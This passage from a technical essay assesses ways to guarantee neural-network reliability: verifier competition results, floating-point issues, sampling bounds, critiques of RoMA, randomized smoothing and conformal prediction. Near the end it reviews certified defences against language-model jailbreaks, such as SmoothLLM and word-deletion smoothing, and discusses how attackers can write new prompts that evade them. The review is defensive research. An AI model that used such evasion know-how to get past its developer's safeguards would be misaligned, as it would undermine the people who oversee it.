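| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
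| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

VGG16, the largest network in the table, is one of those with a perfect score, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel. α,β-CROWN took less than half a minute on each of 15 of the 18 VGG16 problems, and more than 17 minutes on each of the other three.

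The number of undecided ReLUs, those that could be either on or off within the region, seems to matter more, because a verifier may have to split them. The Relusplitter benchmark makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them to have more undecided ReLUs, without changing the function they compute. An engineer who wants a proof can instead train a network to have few undecided ReLUs.

The traffic-sign result is less impressive than it looks. All 36 answers are counterexamples, and no tool proved a single property of those networks.

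Splitting accounts for much of the recent progress. The organisers entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison somewhat understates what simple bounds can do, because several benchmarks leave out cases that such bounds can already settle.

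Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers specifically for verification and proposed them as a benchmark. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one classifier labels 84 percent of the test images correctly. For 66 percent of the images, α,β-CROWN can also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the two figures are about 57 and 35 percent. Across six such networks, 5 percent of 60,000 proof attempts had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

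Giving up accuracy for provable stability can be a bad choice for a vendor. The expense company could reasonably prefer a receipt reader that is right 99 percent of the time to one that is right 84 percent of the time but often provably stable. It could then bound the more accurate reader's failure rate by sampling.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply together numbers that each depend on the input, then pass the results through a softmax. To make a usable benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team built image transformers with only two or three layers and replaced the standard layer normalisation with a simpler component. These networks classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each property allows every pixel to change by one step out of 255. The team removed images that were easy to attack or easy to prove,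 which left 200 problems. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them and Vibecheck 111.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200, including many that no other tool could settle, and took about a second for each. This may be a real advance, but it's too early to count it as one. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team warns that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers because it contains hardly any properties known to be false. The organisers had no counterexample to justify a penalty, so ACT received full marks.

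### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

The proofs above treat the network as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100 million plus 1 minus 100 million gives 0, but 100 million minus 100 million plus 1 gives 1. Two processors that add up the same layer in different orders can produce slightly different outputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* showed that attackers can exploit such differences.

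The competition organisers met this problem when tools disagreed. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it met the requirements to within a small tolerance. Suppose the property of the small network is y ≤ 1, which holds with no margin. One tool proves it, and another returns x = 1.00005 as a counterexample, with y also equal to 1.00005. That input is outside the region, but organisers using a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept it and count both tools as correct.

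In 2026 Ladner and colleagues therefore required a counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the region, and they ran the network on that input in one fixed software environment. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was accepted, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still scored, but tools that had claimed a proof were not penalized.

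The organisers call this a compromise. Their reference run also rounds, so an input very close to the limit might fall on the other side on a different machine. A certificate has the same problem, and a margin would help. The first proof in this section shows that y is at most 1 when the property allows 1.5, which leaves 0.5 for rounding errors. An assessor could require a margin larger than the deployed system's worst rounding error, although somebody would have to work out that error.

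Verifiers also round numbers in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers claim that it accounts for this. They made the claim without qualification in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, but in 2026 they limited it to runs on CPUs. That excludes runs on GPUs, which now give most of the leading tools, including PyRAT, much of their speed.

### Why a verifier needs checkable proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an assessor has no similar test for the answer "proved". The difference comes from the problem itself. The offending input is always short evidence of a violation, but as far as anyone knows, the absence of violations may have no short proof.

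Verification tools sometimes give wrong answers. The organisers count incorrect results together with claimed violations that lack a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and Agate, a one-person project, had 955. Agate's author reports a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark that its own team had proposed and that contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

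Vibecheck had none, which is remarkable for a program that an AI system largely wrote. But a clean record on a few thousand problems doesn't prove that its results are always correct, and an assessor who relies on them is trusting a program that is hard to inspect, like the one being assessed.

It is better for the verifier to write out its reasoning as a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the small network, the proof would list the two cases and the arithmetic that proves each one. In the first case, y = x and x ≤ 1 together give y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.5. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that the arithmetic is correct. It doesn't need to search, and it can avoid rounding errors by using exact fractions. ACT's 200 answers would be easy to settle if they came with proofs like this.

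Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition. The main drawback is proof size, since a search that splits into a million cases may produce a proof with a million entries. A checked proof would remove the doubt about the verifier, but it would still apply to the real-number model of the network, which differs from the deployed system.

### How far proofs reach into transformers

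Verification tools for language have mostly avoided analysing the transformer itself. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a point in a 30-dimensional space, and a small network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs sorts the points into two classes. One version is meant to recognise users who ask whether they are talking to a machine. The tools verify only the small network, and the region is the smallest box that contains the points for a sentence and a set of its misspelled and reworded versions.

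A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording might fall outside it. The verifier found 662 of the 1,080 properties to be false, but a counterexample might be a point that no sentence produces. The proof also doesn't cover the language model, which does most of the language processing.

Verifiers can handle transformers directly if the input is small enough. Another benchmark uses image generators, some of them transformers, whose only inputs are a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The two best tools settled 20 of its 21 problems.

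A separate line of research tries to prove how accurate a transformer is over all its inputs by using an understanding of how the model works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list and count the errors. This is feasible for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, of which there are about 16.8 million, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

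A compact proof replaces most of those runs with an argument about the weights. For example, if the proof shows that the attention layer favours larger numbers, it only has to bound how far the rest of the model could make the answer wrong. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, but that accuracy is still an average over inputs.

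The main obstacle is that a trained network contains many small deviations that the explanation leaves out. They look like noise, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of each one. These worst cases add up from one step to the next, so the guaranteed accuracy may be too low to be useful.

Later work has also used small models. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Its proofs ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks.

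That is a modest saving on a problem with only 14,400 possible inputs. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a proof about a language model's behaviour on all of them would have to rely almost entirely on understanding its weights.

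## Bounding a failure rate by sampling

The number of inputs a sampling test needs depends on how low a failure rate the assessor wants to demonstrate, and is the same for any network. To show that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs, an assessor needs to test about 3,000, whether the system has 300 ReLUs or a trillion parameters, and whether it could receive 14,400 different inputs or 10⁴⁷⁰.

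The test has five steps.

1. The assessor writes down the system version, the input distribution, the grader, p*, α and the number of inputs n.
2. The assessor draws n inputs from the distribution, each independently of the others.
3. The system processes them, and the grader counts the failures, k.
4. The assessor computes an upper bound on the failure rate at confidence 1 − α.
5. The system passes if the bound is no higher than p*.

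### The bound after a clean run

Suppose the true failure rate is p. Because the draws are independent, the chance of n inputs in a row without a failure is (1 − p) to the power n. The bound p_u is the failure rate at which that chance has dropped to exactly α:

$$(1-p_u)^n = \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

If the true rate were above p_u, a clean run of this length would have had less than an α chance of happening. Setting p_u equal to p* and solving for n gives the length of run the assessor needs:

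$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p^*)}.$$

For p* = 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, n is 2,995. For small failure rates, the bound is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence and 4.6/n at 99 percent. These approximations are accurate enough for planning.

A test that allows no failures is hard on decent systems, such as the expense network that fails on only 1 in 2,000 over-limit receipts. A fairer test draws more receipts and tolerates a few failures. The Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934, covers this case. After k failures in n inputs, p_u is the solution of

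$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_u^{\,i}\,(1-p_u)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate is p_u. With k = 0 it reduces to the clean-run formula. One failure in 3,000 receipts gives a bound of 0.16 percent, so the network fails at p* = 0.001. Larger samples leave more room:

| Receipts drawn | Failures allowed | Chance that the 1-in-2,000 network passes |
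|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 92% |

A network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing each of these tests. The extra receipts protect the vendor rather than the public, so it seems fair for the vendor to pay for them.

Clopper–Pearson only works if every output either passes or fails. Some graders give partial credit, such as the share of lines on a receipt that the network read correctly. Hoeffding's inequality covers any independent scores between 0 and 1. If p̂ is the average loss in the sample and p the true average, then

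$$P(p \ge \hat{p} + t) \le e^{-2nt^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

inputs are enough for a margin of t. The margin is squared, which makes small margins very expensive. Hoeffding's inequality ignores how spread out the scores are, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which half of them are 0 and half are 1. After 3,000 clean receipts it gives a bound of 2.2 percent, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.1 percent.

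| Target | Clean run | Hoeffding, with a margin of p* |
|---|---|---|
| p* = 0.001 at 95% confidence | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| p* = 0.001 at 99% confidence | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| p* = 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The Hoeffding column still allows no failures, because the margin alone equals p*. There is no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for outputs that simply pass or fail. For partial scores, the empirical Bernstein inequality accounts for the observed spread. If every score in the sample is perfect, it gives a margin of 0.001 at 95 percent confidence with fewer than 10,000 inputs.

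### Certifying one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl correctly say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample needed to certify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence, but they don't do the calculation. The developer would need 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73 million years to test at 1,000 images a second. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative" and warn that developers may have to abandon models that are safe enough, which at this failure rate would happen to every model.

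A clean run would be 500 million times shorter. The same computer could process 4.6 billion images in 53 days, but it is unclear where that many independent, correctly labelled pictures of pedestrians would come from. The hourly limit for braking implies a maximum failure rate of roughly one in 100 trillion images, and a clean run long enough to verify that rate would take nearly 16,000 years.

The test looks more feasible if it counts hours of driving. It then needs 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which a fleet of 10 million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would cover in about 18 months. However, somebody would have to record every failure, and the cars would have to be on the road before anyone could certify them.

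Software engineers reached the same impasse decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

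Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years, and at one input a month it is 16 days. They set this exception aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. The exception matters more for systems like the expense network, which makes separate decisions that a computer can replay much faster than staff submit claims.

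In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for validating ultra-high dependability in complex software. They did not think such levels were absurd. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of a single such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

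Computing has since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The weak point then becomes the test equipment and the grader, which they call the oracle. An assessor who sees a 2 percent chance that a bug in the grader is hiding failures cannot justifiably be 99 percent sure of the result, however many images the system processes. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand on what testing can show, but they deny having set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can afford to collect.

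Conventional aviation software gets past this problem with a different kind of argument. Littlewood and Strigini point out that careful development and proof are evidence that a program may contain no faults, but not evidence of any particular failure rate. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone can argue that a learned model has no faults, because its failures are too easy to find. If they are right, a regulator can't use this argument for a neural network when testing is not enough. The regulator would then have to accept a higher failure rate, at least during a system's first years of use, and defend that choice in public.

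### Getting by with fewer samples

Several methods try to estimate a rare failure rate from a modest number of runs. Each relies on some extra knowledge or assumption.

Importance sampling draws more inputs from where failures are likely, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. The expense network, for example, fails mostly on handwritten receipts, which make up 0.5 percent of over-limit receipts. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 handwritten receipts, too few to measure their failure rate. The assessor could instead draw 1,500 handwritten and 1,500 printed receipts, then weight the handwritten failure rate by 0.005 and the printed failure rate by 0.995.

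Oversampling handwritten receipts measures their failure rate well. But 1,500 printed receipts with no failures only bound the printed failure rate at 0.2 percent, which is twice p* = 0.001. The method needs fewer samples to measure the failures the assessor already suspects, but it leaves fewer for the others. It also makes the estimate unstable, since one printed failure moves it 199 times as far as one handwritten failure. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) object to importance sampling because a few samples with large weights can ruin the estimate.

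Another approach, called splitting, moves towards failure in stages. It keeps the inputs that came closest to failing, makes new variations of them and repeats. This requires a score that measures how close each input came to failing, and it can miss failures with no near misses around them.

### How RoMA works

RoMA, the tool behind Levy and Perl's certificate, also uses a score, but fits a curve to the score's values. It works as follows for one image.

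1. Make random variations of the image, typically 1,000, in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount.
2. Run the network on each variation and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label. A variation counts as a failure if this number exceeds a threshold c, such as 60 percent.
3. Use the Anderson–Darling test, which pays particular attention to extreme values, to check whether the recorded numbers follow a normal curve.
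4. If they do not, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each number x by (x^λ − 1)/λ, or by ln x if λ is 0, with λ chosen to make the result as normal as possible. Test again, and report failure if the numbers still do not fit.
5. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and find how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the mean, z = (c − μ)/σ. If step 4 was needed, c goes through the same transformation. The area under the normal curve beyond z is the estimated failure rate.

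(Levy and Perl also write δ for this threshold, which has nothing to do with p*.)

In Levy and Katz's example, the wrong-label confidence averages 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the network should fail on about 4 percent of variations. They ran 10,000 variations to draw this curve, which is enough to estimate a failure rate that high by counting the failures.

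Fitting a curve saves work only when failures are too rare to count. On a normal curve, one value in a billion lies more than 6 standard deviations above the mean. A thousand runs give a good estimate of the mean and standard deviation, and the curve's formula then gives the failure rate, so 1,000 runs replace 4.6 billion. This saving depends entirely on assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data, since a sample of 1,000 rarely contains a value even 4 standard deviations above the mean.

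Suppose the scores follow a normal curve perfectly, except that one variation in a million makes the network 95 percent confident in a wrong label. A sample of 1,000 has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no such variation. The Anderson–Darling test then cannot detect the exception, and RoMA may report a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ when the true rate is 1,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss such a narrow region and falsely certify an unsafe system.

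The Anderson–Darling test can find evidence against a normal distribution, but finding none in 1,000 values does not establish the shape of the curve at probabilities of one in a billion. The test therefore can't stop the algorithm from treating an abnormal distribution as normal, though Levy and Katz rely on it to do so when they argue that their results are sound. Even with perfectly normal scores, the estimate at that level could easily be five times too high or too low, because the sample gives only an approximate mean and standard deviation. The algorithm returns a single number with no margin for this error.

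In a standard set of 10,000 small photographs, fewer than 13 percent passed the first normality check, before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA gave an answer in 82 percent of runs in one experiment and 90 percent in another. Levy and Katz suggest using a larger sample or different images when it gives no answer. Switching images is risky for a certificate, because the images that RoMA can't handle may also be the ones on which the network behaves strangely.

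### What the validation shows

The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025). It compares RoMA with Exact Count, a verification algorithm that finds the true failure rate by splitting the input region until it can label each piece safe or unsafe.

Exact Count finished on six small synthetic networks, and RoMA's results were within one percentage point of its results on all six. RoMA took about 8 minutes per network, while Exact Count took between 4 minutes and an hour and was faster on two of them. On five ACAS Xu networks, RoMA produced results in 10 to 15 minutes, but Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, so it is not known whether RoMA's results are correct. The experiment therefore does not support Levy and Perl's summary, which gives ACAS Xu as an example of the networks on which the two methods agreed.

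The six networks also had very high failure rates, from 10.6 to 95.4 percent. An error of one percentage point is small next to those, but it is ten times an acceptable failure rate of 0.001 and ten million times one of 10⁻⁹. A method can estimate the middle of a distribution very well and still be badly wrong about its far tail. RoMA also underestimated the failure rates of four of the six networks. It estimated 9.6 percent for the network that fails on 10.6 percent of inputs, but a certifier needs an upper bound that errs toward overestimating the failure rate.

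The language experiment has the same limitation. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They imitated typing errors by replacing single characters in 500 sentences, with 500 variations of each. Using RoMA, they estimated that the two versions keep the right answer 94.44 and 93.94 percent of the time. They then tested every possible replacement in all 1,821 sentences and got 94.61 and 93.84 percent.

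Those estimates are close, even though the scores failed the normality test after the transformation. Levy and colleagues conclude that the numbers may be useful for comparing models without a formal guarantee, which seems fair. But the model failed on more than 5 percent of inputs, so the sample contained about 14,000 failures, and simply counting them would have worked too. When they swapped words for similar ones instead, the scores were normally distributed for 82 percent of sentences in one version and 75 percent in the other, so up to a quarter of the sentences would still have had no valid estimate.

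A convincing validation would test RoMA on networks with known failure rates of one in a million or lower, and check whether it underestimates those rates. A researcher could build such networks by planting rare failures of known frequency.

### From one image to a whole category

RoMA's result applies to variations of one image. gRoMA extends it to a category, such as "airplane" or "pedestrian". It draws images from the category, runs RoMA on those the network classifies correctly, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

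Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tried this in *gRoMA* on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, using 100 images per category. The scores ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for airplanes. With a margin of 5 percentage points, they put the chance of a larger error below 0.16 percent for every category. Even if these figures are correct, they only show that the failure rate for ships is below about 5.5 percent.

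The 0.16 percent figure isn't valid either. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that contains every possible score, and a robustness score can be anything from 0 to 1. With that range, 100 images and a margin of 5 points, the inequality only limits the chance of a larger error to at most 61 percent. Levy and colleagues got a much smaller figure by using a range of five standard deviations either side of the mean, estimated from the same images. An image that scores 30 percent could fall far outside that range, and a sample of 100 may not include one.

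The airplane result also shows how much the score depends on the sample. The researchers used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200, an airliner that also appears in the training data, and expected a high score for that reason. They acknowledge this and the need for an expert to supply representative images. But the 99.91 percent applies to only one type of airliner, and a buyer who saw only the category name would think it covered other airplanes too, such as biplanes.

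### How a valid test goes wrong

The Clopper–Pearson calculation is a theorem, so a certificate based on it fails only if someone violates its conditions. Most kinds of violation leave traces that an assessor can look for.

Sampling gives a weaker bound when the samples are dependent. Suppose the 3,000 receipts come from 300 business trips, with ten receipts from each. Receipts from the same trip tend to pass or fail together because they share a country, a camera and a traveller. If they always do, the sample contains only 300 independent results, and a test with no failures bounds the failure rate at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The problem is worse for video because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Similarly, testing a thousand variations of each of 100 photographs still gives the assessor information about only 100 photographs.

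The assessor can look for this before any failure occurs by checking whether inputs share a source and whether the network's confidence varies less within a trip than between trips. The simplest remedy is to draw one receipt per trip.

A vendor can make a system look more reliable by changing the test after seeing the results. For example, a vendor might find two failures among 3,000 receipts, both handwritten. It then declares handwriting outside the input domain, removes all 15 handwritten receipts and reports no failures in 2,985. This result is misleading because the vendor chose the new domain to exclude the failures. The same objection applies to choosing the grader, p* or the type of bound after seeing the results. If the vendor gives the assessor a dated record of all these choices before drawing the sample, the assessor can see any later change. The vendor may still narrow the domain,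 but then has to test on a fresh sample.

**Repeated attempts.** A network with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 has a 5 percent chance of passing a 2,995-receipt test. If the vendor can try 20 times with fresh receipts, or submit 20 such networks, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 64 percent. The danger is greatest near the limit, since a network with twice that failure rate has only about a 5 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

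For 20 attempts, dividing α by 20 only doubles the number of receipts that must be processed without an error, from 2,995 to about 5,990. This correction requires knowing the number of attempts, so the assessor should hold the test inputs and log every run. Otherwise, a certificate that reports only the successful attempt looks the same as one based on a single test. Re-testing on fresh inputs is also a good check, because a system that passed by luck is unlikely to pass again.

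Fixing the system between attempts also produces a new version, which needs its own test. Engineers have long tried to reuse old results by modelling how reliability improves as they remove faults. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. Retraining a network may change every weight, so its earlier failure-free runs are weak evidence about the retrained version.

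An assessor who sees one failure may be tempted to keep drawing receipts until the bound drops below p*, which is a less obvious form of repeated testing. If the assessor extends the sample to about 4,740 receipts after one failure, 6,290 after two and 7,750 after three, a network whose true failure rate is exactly p* passes about 11 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. If the assessor kept extending the sample indefinitely, the network would eventually pass. A reader can detect the extensions by comparing the final sample size with the one on record.

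A sequential test allows the assessor to check results along the way without this penalty. In Abraham Wald's version, from the 1940s, the assessor sets an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. With rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a 5 percent chance of error in either direction, a network passes after 3,270 receipts with no failures. Each failure raises the number of receipts needed by about 2,560, and two failures within the first 1,800 or so end the test with a rejection.

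The sequential test benefits the vendor of a good network. A network that fails on 1 in 10,000 receipts passes it about 95 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the test that requires a clean run of 2,995. But nobody knows in advance how long the sequential test will take, and it can run for a long time if the network's failure rate falls between the two rates. The stopping rule must be recorded before the test starts.

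The bound applies only to the distribution the assessor sampled. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. If at most a share s of the new inputs is of a new kind, and the rest follow the old distribution, the new failure rate is at most the old bound plus s. A new office that contributes 1 percent of receipts could raise a certified bound of 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent.

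The company can watch for this by comparing current receipts with the certification sample on things it can count, such as supplier, language and handwriting. It can also train a small classifier to tell old receipts from new ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on receipts it has not seen, the distribution has changed. Neither method shows whether the change affects the failure rate, so the company should also have clerks grade a random sample of decisions every month.

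In *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani propose computing the probability of failure from a logical description of the system and a probability model of its surroundings, instead of estimating it from a sample. This removes the sampling error, but the amount of computation can grow exponentially, and the answer still depends on how accurately the model represents the surroundings.

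When a certified failure rate is very low, even a tiny shift in the inputs matters. If a detector certified at 10⁻⁹ per image always misses pedestrians in a new kind of reflective coat, and those coats appear in one image in 100 million, its failure rate is 11 times the limit. Ruling that out would require knowing the mix of images on real roads to within a few parts in a billion.

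## Attaching guarantees to individual outputs

A network that passes at p* = 0.001 may still approve about 40 of 40,000 over-limit receipts, and the certificate doesn't show which ones. Several methods try to provide guarantees for individual outputs by wrapping the model in another procedure. Depending on the method, this procedure gives a range of input changes that cannot alter the answer, gives a list of answers that usually includes the right one, or refers the case to a person. Most of these guarantees also hold only on average.

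### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing produces answers that provably stay the same when someone changes the input slightly. It only has to run the network, not analyse its weights as verifiers do, so it works for a network of any size or design. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how large a change it can guarantee against.

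The method replaces the original classifier f with a new one, g. For an image x, g returns the class that f returns most often when every pixel of x receives random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Certifying one image takes four steps.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that answer comes up.
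3. Use the Clopper–Pearson method to turn the count into p_A, a lower confidence bound on the answer's true share of the vote.
4. If p_A is above one half, report the answer with the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. g gives the same answer after any change to the image smaller than R. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

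The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered version, so f's votes on the two groups cannot differ much. Cohen and colleagues found that when an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the answer loses the most votes if the classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even in that case, the answer keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) of the vote, which is more than half whenever d is below R. Guaranteeing a larger radius would require knowing more about f.

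In the best case, all 100,000 copies agree. With α = 0.001, p_A is then 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. On a normal distribution, that probability corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations above the mean, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.9. An attacker could change 1,000 pixels by 15 steps out of 255 without affecting g's answer. Using ten times as many copies would only raise the radius to 2.2. If p_A were 0.9, the radius would be 0.64.

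More noise allows a larger radius but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a smoothed network with σ = 0.25 labelled 67 percent of images correctly, and 49 percent correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44 percent correctly, and 12 percent correctly with a radius of at least 3. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate, using 100 noisy copies of the image, took 0.15 seconds, but at σ = 0.25 the network abstained on 12 percent of images.

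Such a certificate guarantees only that the answer is constant, not that it is correct. If the expense network reads "1 200" as 200 and keeps doing so under noise, the wrong approval gets a large radius. The certificate also applies only to g, so it does not cover the faster f if the vendor sells that instead. Because α applies to each certificate separately, as many as 40 of 40,000 certificates could be invalid on average at α = 0.001.

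### Noise for words

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that noise can be added to a photograph but not to the tokens that language models read, because the word "refuse" plus 0.3 is not a word. Text also varies in length, and inserting one word shifts every word after it. Researchers have therefore tried hiding or deleting random words instead of adding noise.

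Suppose a text has n words, each copy shows only s of them, and an attacker changes d. The share of copies that show none of the changed words is

$$\binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

Copies that show none of the changed words look the same as before the attack, so the model gives the same answers on them, and the attacker can influence only the rest. If a text has 50 words, each copy shows 5 and the attacker changes 3, then 72 percent of the copies are unaffected. When there are two possible answers, the attack cannot change the winner if it had more than 78 percent of the vote. If each copy showed half the words, a single changed word would appear in half the copies, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough. The guarantee therefore requires a model that can classify a text from a small fraction of its words.

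Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, fill the gaps with synonyms so that the model gets readable text. With ChatGPT-3.5, they report an average certified radius of 1.58 changed words for film reviews, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. These radii are small, and the proof behind them looks doubtful. It requires that the copy not depend on the hidden words, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. A changed word can therefore still affect copies that the proof assumes are identical. A language model also first trims each text to its most important words, and the radius counts changes to the trimmed text, even though one changed word in the original could alter what gets trimmed.

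Deleting words at random can also protect against attackers who insert or remove words. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger share of longer texts, which raised the average certified radius by more than 50 percent over earlier methods on tasks such as spam detection. They acknowledge that the number of edits only roughly measures a change in meaning. For example, two insertions turn "Approve this claim" into "Do not approve this claim". A classifier with a certified radius of two edits around the first sentence must give both sentences the same label, so it will get one of them wrong.

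Other work uses smoothing to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that changing at least k characters in the attacker's added text would always disable the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that this happens with probability at least 1 − ε, and suggests estimating ε from data. This is more realistic, but the estimate comes from known attacks, and an attacker can write new ones that still work after such changes.

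*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) theoretically analyses smoothing defences in general. It also reports that its method works on closed models and against attacks designed to get around it. All these defences depend on a grader to recognise harmful responses.

### Lists that usually contain the right answer

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of one, and controls how often the list leaves out the right answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that works with any trained model. For the expense network and an error target of 10 percent, it goes like this:

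1. Collect 999 receipts that the network did not see in training, with the correct decision for each.
2. Give each receipt a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct decision.
3. Sort the scores. The threshold is the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new receipt, list every decision whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

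If the 900th score is 0.7, the list includes every decision the network assigns a probability of at least 0.3. If the network assigns 0.95 to "refuse" for a receipt, the list has one entry. If it assigns 0.6 to "refuse" and 0.4 to "approve", the list has both, and the company can send the receipt to a clerk.

When the new receipt's score is ranked with the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions, so it has a 90 percent chance of being in the first 900. This requires the receipts to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but last year's receipts followed by this year's may not be, for example if a new office opened in between.

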